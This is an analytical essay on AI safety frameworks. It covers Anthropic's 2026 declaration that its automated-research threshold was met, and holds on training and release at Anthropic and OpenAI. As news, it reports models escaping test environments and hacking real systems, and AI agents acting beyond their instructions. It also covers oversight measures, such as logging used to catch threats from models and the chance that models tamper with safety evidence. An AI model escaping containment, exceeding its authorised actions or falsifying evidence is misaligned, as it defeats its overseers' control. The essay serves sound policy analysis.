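A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the later statement was about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic has good reason to act on such a forecast, because benchmark scores reflect how productive past research was, and a company that waits for them will always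 decide late.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration was in a prospectus, and American law lets investors sue over misleading omissions there, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose the crossing that had nothing to do with its safety policy. It may also have had a commercial reason. In a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026), Yang Liang wrote of the 2 November version that such disclosures support the company's claim to a technical lead and also warn investors that faster research could bring new safety constraints.

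### What the crossing required

Anthropic's policy pairs its own plans for this threshold with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

| Concern | What Anthropic planned to do alone | What it recommended for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse by outsiders | Complete ambitious research projects on security; become better at breaking its own filters than the outsiders it pays to try | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
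| Insiders | Log all critical AI development work centrally and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models | A strong argument that staff with the highest access, including the chief executive, gain no significant ability to cause one |
| The models' own goals | Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, using interpretability and deliberate attempts to fool the assessments | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, allowing for the chance that they have tampered with the evidence |
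| Outside checks | Publish Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent party | Third parties that decide who has to make these arguments and whether they are good enough |

Nothing stops if the left-hand plans are late. Anthropic also notes that they only summarise commitments it made elsewhere. It had already been working on the security projects, the logging and the filters as goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, regardless of whether it had crossed the threshold. It met the goal for the filters in October, before the declaration.

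The clearest new duty is outside review. When a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must show the report to independent reviewers. It can withhold from them only what it must for legal reasons. Together, the reviewers must see every section, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their opinion of the redactions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. METR's review covered only one section of the August report, so a review under this rule would be wider.

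The declaration may not have triggered even this review. The rule applies to reports that cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that its rate of progress met the threshold but that its newest released model probably did not. The policy has no rule for deciding which model has crossed the threshold when the pace of research doubles. A broad reading would require the review for the next report, while a strict one would let Anthropic wait until it designates a particular model as highly capable.

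Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay depend on the same term. They apply if Anthropic is clearly ahead of all competitors, or if all those close to it have strong protections. The wording here is broader, since Anthropic can count as ahead if it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Both promises require evidence about competitors that may be difficult to obtain. For the first, Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model, but Mowshowitz thought METR's findings also matched what OpenAI had been saying. For the second, it would need strong evidence that every close competitor had contained the risk. In the passages of the 10 November filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic does not claim that either promise applies. It wrote that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would report further.

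### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Cotra had concluded four days before the declaration that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and called METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. The researchers who leaned against a crossing were assessing the situation in July, and Cotra was assessing it in the autumn, so their views are compatible. Cotra worried more that the acceleration would compound. Extending the trend would lead to AI far beyond human ability within a year, though Cotra presented this as a naive extrapolation.

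Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion and added that none of it had to happen, because the companies could choose to stop or others could stop them. He approved of Anthropic letting METR in, but wanted Congress to demand the full report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

The public protest came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the "breakneck pursuit" of AI that can build itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), whose newsletter the Center for AI Safety publishes, report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the Center led a statement released that day, and that it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including winners of the Nobel Prize and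 the Turing Award.

A better Risk Report would do little for people who object to recursive self-improvement itself. They want Anthropic to stay below this threshold or turn back after crossing it, and neither is the expected response under its policy. The protest was also about much more than the declaration. Its timing fits a campaign aimed at the share offering, and its organisers would probably have objected just as strongly if Anthropic had not declared the threshold met.

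Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware reported, Anthropic had said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because halting alone would just change who was in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much the same position in the October prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Halting then would be very damaging to the company, because reaching the threshold means the plan is succeeding.

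Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of its co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories accelerate.

According to Yang, Anthropic also wrote to investors on 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It said it was considering a policy change to preserve human control. The statement about Claude is closer to a limit than Anthropic's list of safeguards, because it identifies something the company does not intend to do. But it is a statement of plans, and the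 company could satisfy it by keeping people involved while the research continued to speed up.

### How well the case fits the criticism

The episode only partly matches what critics of graduated safety levels had predicted. Anthropic reached the threshold it associated with some of the gravest dangers, and its first response was to consider the implications. But the critics expected a developer to continue because it had finished the safeguards on a list. Anthropic had no list it was required to finish, so it could not be late. Crossing the threshold now prompted reporting rather than a new level of protection.

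The same announcement would have required much more of Anthropic under the 2025 policy, which called for ASL-4 security, a standard the company had never defined. It might have had to define and meet that standard, find interim measures, or stop. It might also have argued that the rule applied to an actual model and not to a forecast. We can't know which it would have chosen, because it had withdrawn the pause commitment nine months earlier. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether graduated safety levels with a working pause clause can stop a developer, but better evidence that Anthropic dropped the clause before the situation it was written for arose.

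The episode also bears on the argument for removing the clause. Karnofsky, and Williams and Freund, had warned that a company will avoid declaring a threshold if doing so is very burdensome. Anthropic declared this one once the burden was small, and before it thought any released model had met it. They would have expected this, but the prospectus gave Anthropic separate reasons to be candid, and in August its public wording had still been more reassuring than its private estimate.

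Critics worry most that preparing for the next level leaves too little attention for whether to continue at all. On paper, the new policy handles this better than the old one. The checklist of ASL-3 safeguards did not require Anthropic to consider whether a model was worth its risks, but the company must now explain in each Risk Report why it believes the benefits justify them. The last report appeared in August and the longest permitted interval is six months, so the next is due by February 2027. The chief executive and McCandlish will make the final judgement on it.

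## When developers have held back, did a safety level cause it?

Judging by the reasons developers gave, safety levels mostly did not cause them to hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training, internal use or release several times in 2026, and there is much sign that a safety level played a part in only one case. The companies usually said that a model had misbehaved or that their staff thought the safeguards were inadequate. But most of these holds were meant to end once the company had better protections, which is how defenders of safety levels had said a pause should work.

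| Hold | What the company held back | How long | What would end it | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic), before March 2023 | Release | About six months | More confidence in its safety | No framework existed |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI), July 2025 | Release | Less than a month | Further safety tests | Perhaps in part |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | General release | No end date | Safeguards good enough for models of its class | No, according to Anthropic |
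| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run; some internal use | Two weeks for the first; no end date for the others | For internal use, more secure computing environments | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | No end date | "Additional safeguards" | OpenAI gave other reasons |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Release | No end date | Meeting OpenAI's "bar" | OpenAI gave other reasons |
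| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment | Anthropic gave other reasons |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic gave other reasons |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days | The calendar | Anthropic gave other reasons |

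In every case, people inside the company made the decision.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the delay moved pretraining from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the new model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

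Other measures restricted models that Anthropic had already trained or would soon train. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers were below the standard it believed more capable models needed. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

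The last restriction was of a new kind. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

In recent months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that most came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models), and that they moved indefinitely. More than 100 others were now following, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. These transfers probably slow the next model and speed up the safeguards, which makes a later hold less likely or shorter, but they are not a hold themselves. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

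Neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the pretraining delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", in words quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's CEO argued for going more slowly and did not present the delay as a step towards stopping, which he still considered neither feasible nor desirable.

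### Did the RSP or the new threshold lead to the delay?

Anthropic had declared its automated R&D threshold met twenty days earlier, and Constantin points out the timing. But Amodei mentions neither the threshold nor the RSP in the reasons that Constantin, Johnson, Lotz, Nolan and Ortutay report.

Amodei attributes the measures to his proposals for a federal law on frontier AI rather than to Anthropic's existing policy. His essay sets out five principles for the law, and he describes Anthropic's actions as showing its belief in those principles and as a first step towards following them voluntarily. The 14-day wait, for example, is a short version of a waiting period that he wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer.

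The policy probably didn't require the pretraining delay. Its two remaining promises to delay both depend on evidence about competitors. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests he didn't think Anthropic had a clear lead, and he reported no evidence that every close competitor had contained the risk. The delay fits the policy's statement that Anthropic would strongly consider such a pause, but that statement left the company free to decide either way.

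A safety level seems more likely to have caused the release pause. The pause and ASL-3 share the premise that more capable models need stronger classifiers, and Anthropic built its first classifiers of this kind to meet ASL-3. A company that had never had safety levels might not have had a standard by which to judge its classifiers inadequate. So the levels may have contributed to the pause through the habits and tools they left behind, even though Amodei cited no requirement.

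Several other causes are at least as plausible. Johnson recalls that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal test environments, and some had hacked into real systems. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and in the two weeks before the announcement Anthropic faced a public protest and a critical statement from researchers. Unusually fast progress could also have led to both the threshold declaration and the delay.

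### OpenAI's holds in August and September

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) attributes the slowdown in both development and release to security and alignment concerns.

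Of all the holds, this is the one most plausibly caused by a safety level. If the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face had reached the Critical level, as some experts thought, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a halt. OpenAI also used the phrase "cyber-critical capabilities" in the title of its August announcement, which suggests that its staff had the framework in mind. However, any company would have reason to stop and investigate after a model broke out. OpenAI might well have paused without a framework, so it is hard to tell how much the level mattered.

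OpenAI's two September holds are easier to classify. The company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had acted beyond their instructions. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The following week, on 28 September, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

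Beaumont describes a delay, though the Otago Daily Times headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), suggests something more final. The difference matters here because a company that scraps a model has given it up, while one that delays it expects to improve it and continue.

OpenAI did not invoke the Preparedness Framework in the statements that Beaumont quotes, and Lotz attributes the training delay to what a model had done. OpenAI's condition for resuming is very close to the framework's rule for Critical models, but the two differ in who can hold the company to them. If OpenAI had declared a model Critical, it would have had to specify safeguards that met a Critical standard, and California's SB 53 requires it to follow its published framework. Because it paused on its own initiative, it could resume when it felt confident. I know of no evidence that OpenAI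 avoided the declaration for this reason, but a company in its position has little to gain from making one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it to selected companies and organisations to find and repair them. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of that class once it had suitable safeguards.

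The model is the most prominent product Anthropic has withheld, but Anthropic wrote in its system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the RSP. This is unsurprising, because the danger was hacking, and the RSP had no capability threshold for it.

OpenAI did have safety levels for hacking, and two months earlier it had launched GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards for its High level. As critics would expect, OpenAI added the safeguards its level required and launched, while Anthropic, which had no level for hacking, had to ask whether its model should be on sale at all. But two launches are very little evidence. Mythos Preview seems to have been much better at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex, and the companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic might have restricted the model just as tightly if the RSP had included a threshold for hacking, perhaps by counting restricted access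 as one of the required safeguards.

### Holds before and beside the levels

Developers held models back before safety levels existed. In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for about nine months because it worried that people would use it to produce misleading text.

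Both delays lasted longer than any completed hold in the table since then. Companies now have much more to lose by waiting, so the shorter holds don't show that safety levels made them less patient. In 2019 OpenAI had no product to sell, and Anthropic had few customers when it held back Claude, whereas a delay in 2026 can lose a company revenue and part of its lead. But the early cases do show that a developer can hold back on judgement alone, so a hold by a company with safety levels is not by itself evidence that the levels work.

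In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. He wanted more safety tests because a company cannot take weights back once it has published them. OpenAI released the model in early August, after training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and concluding that even this version fell short of the High level. That safety level may have lengthened the delay slightly by giving staff a specific question to answer before launch, although no one found that the model had crossed it.

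### Capability and behaviour

The levels may have mattered so little in 2026 because they depend on what a model is able to do, not on how it behaves. Jain objected to what GPT-6.1 Astra did when it pursued a task too stubbornly. None of the three fields in OpenAI's framework covers stubbornness, so a model could stay below High in all of them and still ignore the limits its users set.

Hubinger acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how to test whether a model would misbehave. Companies still have no agreed threshold for bad behaviour, but they have now seen incidents of it. When staff watch a model get round a security control, they can conclude that something is wrong without a validated test.

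The frameworks' promised advantage was that a developer would stop because of a test result, before anything went wrong. OpenAI's holds of August and September came after things had gone wrong. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better example of acting early, but Amodei made that decision without pointing to a threshold. Defenders might fairly reply that the levels were never meant to replace ordinary caution, just as a hospital with a formal procedure for declaring an emergency still expects its doctors to act on what they see, but accepting this means giving up some of that promised advantage.

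### Are these the pauses that defenders described?

If executives held back on their own judgement, the critics' case is stronger, because the same people would presumably have done much the same without safety levels and can do the opposite next time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this objection to Amodei's first essay in September. He accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself, particularly when the person proposing the plan ran the company that was winning. In November, Anthropic was still due to decide for itself in January whether it had made enough progress.

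Outsiders can at least see more than before. Johnson reports that Anthropic has placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture inside the company, with model access similar to an employee's. They may be able to tell whether the new protections are as good as Anthropic believes. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier companies to admit such evaluators and would let the government block a release or training run that poses an unacceptable risk.

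Defenders of safety levels can point out that Anthropic's launches resume when its classifiers improve, and OpenAI's training resumes when it has more safeguards. This is what Hubinger and others meant by a conditional pause, and it would be odd to credit their idea only when a company cites the relevant clause of its policy.

However, Hubinger wanted developers to write down the conditions beforehand so that others could check them. None of the conditions attached to the 2026 holds is specific enough to check. If, hypothetically, the classifiers now miss 5% of dangerous requests, Anthropic could end its release pause when they miss 4% or 1%, or it could decide that the old standard was too strict and end the pause at 5%. Each would be consistent with what it announced. The ASL-3 standard was also vague about how many successful attacks were too many, but it did say what kinds of attacker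 the safeguards had to stop.

I therefore think the critics are right about what caused most of these holds, while the defenders are right about the form the holds took. The holds also count against the broader worry that working with safety levels makes staff forget that they can stop. After nearly three years under a framework, OpenAI's researchers still objected to a finished model, and the company held it back. But none of this required them to consider leaving a kind of model unbuilt, which is what the critics care about most.

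### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead, and the competitor would not have to wait. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had a day earlier credited self-improvement for the latest Gemini model's gains.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning, but if investors welcomed the hold, it tested the company's resolve less than a hold that lowered the share price would have.

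In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the 42-day delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5–7% of its length. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods until January, and the run that starts then will presumably produce a better model than the November run would have.

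Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay may hurt Anthropic's competitive position considerably and still do very little to postpone the dangers. The delay has some value as a signal that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but it gives the world almost no extra time to prepare.

Lifland expected more from the 14-day wait, because a company has to repeat it with every new generation. He estimated that if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that the law would take effect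 in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was harsher. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but now thought the offer was closer to 85. He wanted the driver to stop. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to become extremely capable. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the true delay would be shorter because staff can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

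Even so, the 14-day wait differs from the other holds in that no safeguard shortens it, which bears on the criticism of ladders. In the earlier worked example, a developer whose safeguards were ready in time did not have to halt at all, but here it has to wait 14 days however well it has prepared. The rule is neither a conditional pause nor a stop rule, because its length is fixed but it still depends on a capability, applying only to models that advance the frontier. Embedded evaluators can also check it easily, provided that the company is honest about which models count.

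Amodei's strategy, which he calls a race to the top, is to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's example therefore draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards AI far beyond human ability. He thought this was a bad trade because he considered even Anthropic's best practices "still woefully inadequate". Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answered that it sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by it, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

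In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay may be costly enough, but six weeks without pretraining, while research continues, hardly counts as an extended pause.

### Thresholds or caps?

Amodei now wants governments to pace the whole industry. According to Johnson, Amodei considered two methods. One is to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research and development. The other is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress could authorise a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause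 is warranted.

Amodei prefers graduated safety levels, with the government judging compliance. This would address both the critics' complaint that companies assess their own work and Anthropic's complaint that a careful company falls behind if it pauses alone. A developer could still prepare its safeguards early and never halt, which Amodei would count as a success.

Lifland prefers the cap on computing power. He thinks any judgement about whether a particular model is safe enough will probably be contested, because so little is known about assessing the risks. He would still give the government the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the dangers of their own work. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, and a company cannot lift it by finishing a list of safeguards. But it would slow careful and careless companies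 equally, so it would not reward companies for making their models safer.

Lifland would go further than either method. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to continue, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. This pause also has conditions, but they depend on what governments agree and what scientists learn, so no single company could meet them by working harder.

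Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposals on the same day as Amodei. Lotz reports that they called for shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits come closer to a stop rule than anything in OpenAI's framework. But they described the limits as evolving, so whoever set them could also raise them.
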